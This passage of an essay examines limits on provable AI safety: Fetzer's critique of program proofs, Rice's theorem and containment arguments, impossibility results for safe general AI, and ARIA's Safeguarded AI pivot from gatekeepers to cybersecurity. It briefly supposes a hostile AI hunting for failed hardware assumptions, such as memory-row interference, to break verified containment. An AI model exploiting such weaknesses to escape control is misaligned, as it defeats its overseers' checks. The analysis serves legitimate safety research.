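Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform on a real computer. Proofs in arithmetic have a similar limit. We can prove that 2 + 2 = 4, but no proof about numbers could show that two litres of alcohol mixed with two litres of water make slightly less than four litres of liquid.

Ten computer scientists sent an angry letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. The standard reply to Fetzer is that careful verifiers don't make the claim he attacked. All engineering guarantees are conditional. A structural engineer can calculate that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if the steel is as strong as the supplier says, and the calculation is useful even though it can't prove the steel's strength. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within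 the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

This reply successfully defends verification, and the seL4 team's published list of assumptions is a good example of stating guarantees conditionally. But the reply concedes Fetzer's conclusion. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it would be "provably physically impossible" for their hardware to break its rules, which is the sort of claim Fetzer objected to. The proof could show only that a break is impossible if the hardware behaves as modelled.

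The bridge comparison also omits adversaries. The loads on a bridge aren't usually chosen to break it, but an attacker or a hostile AI would search for places where the assumptions fail. In many memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already used physical weaknesses of this kind to get into formally verified systems.

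### What Rice's theorem forbids

Other critics argue that safety proofs are impossible even for abstract programs. They usually start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it always outputs an even number". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

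A two-line program shows why this applies to safety:

```
run(other_program)
do_harm()
```

The second line runs only if the other program eventually stops. If the other program contains nothing harmful, a checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could also tell whether the other program stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program.

Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for every program. In a 2021 paper, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this kind of argument that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent AI is safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers only need to verify the particular programs they use. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can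 still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a verifier that can answer "don't know". Proof-carrying code goes further by requiring the programmer to supply a proof, which the verifier only has to check. Programmers can make the proof easier by restricting how they write the program. For example, if every loop has a fixed limit, such as 100 repetitions, the program is certain to stop.

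The verifier rejects some safe programs, though this is a small drawback for a waterworks. For example, a program that follows the Collatz rule from any starting number until it reaches 1 may well always stop, but nobody has proved that it does, so the verifier would have to reject it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, in which case verifying the machine would mean verifying all programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is possible, but today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs, and much of their value comes from doing so. Developers who wanted a guarantee would also need a proof for each of those programs.

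### A program that contradicts its judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends on how the paper defines these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

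In its simplest form, the proof uses a system A that always returns an answer when queried about whether a program will stop. A program G queries A about G itself, then runs forever if A returns "it stops" and stops at once if A returns anything else.

If A is safe, it can't answer that G stops, because giving that answer would make it false. G therefore stops. People who trust A can solve a problem that A can't, because they can follow this short argument and be sure of an answer that A can never give.

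The mathematics is sound, but it shows very little about danger. Declining to answer one puzzle about itself doesn't make a waterworks controller less safe. The people in the argument also have an advantage, since they may assume that A is safe and couldn't solve the puzzle otherwise. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be enough in practice, though they prove a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of always being right.

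### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers verified systems that change their own code. He assumes that a general AI can compute anything a computer can and can keep modifying itself without limit. He shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This result again follows from Rice's theorem, here applied to the property "stays safe after modification".

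He also considers the objection that real computers are finite. A verifier can in principle check every state of a small enough finite machine, but doing this for larger machines may take impossibly long. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. Being able to check one machine therefore doesn't provide a method for checking all the machines it might turn into.

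Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment. If so, a developer could fix the system's weights and verify each new version before releasing it, or let the system modify itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses proof-carrying code and shields, and calls them sacrifices because each means losing some freedom to change, some speed or some exactness in the guarantee.

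He is right that they have a drawback. But his conclusion that only "narrow" AI can keep its certificate depends on his unusual use of "narrow" to mean a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving. An AI that did every human job equally well but never changed would apparently count as narrow, and many people would be very happy with a guarantee for it.

These results rule out a universal safety checker but not guaranteed safe AI, so a system has to be designed for verification from the start. The practical obstacles are the world model and the cost, and one government programme has already had to deal with both.

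### The change of course at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under director David Dalrymple. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme was meant to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

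In November 2025 ARIA stopped a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the task. Dalrymple writes in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would more likely than not have chosen no team, because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. Ammann reports that £18 million meant for this work went to tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to offer a much safer way of using AI than an open chat service. Progress had disproved the idea that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA moved its main applications to cybersecurity and is now spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

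Ammann took over as director and published the new plan in May 2026, while Dalrymple became technical adviser. Besides the technical reason for the change, Ammann gives a political one, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple has become more pessimistic about powerful AI. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to make such systems reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time", and that the next best thing is to control and limit the damage.

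ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. The new tools are still supposed to handle physical and random processes, and the first round of physical projects, including one on medicine supply chains, is running to its planned end. But most of the new effort goes into software and hardware security, where AI-written proofs already work best. The cancelled round would have tested the harder premise that a world model can be accurate enough to support a guarantee about the physical world.
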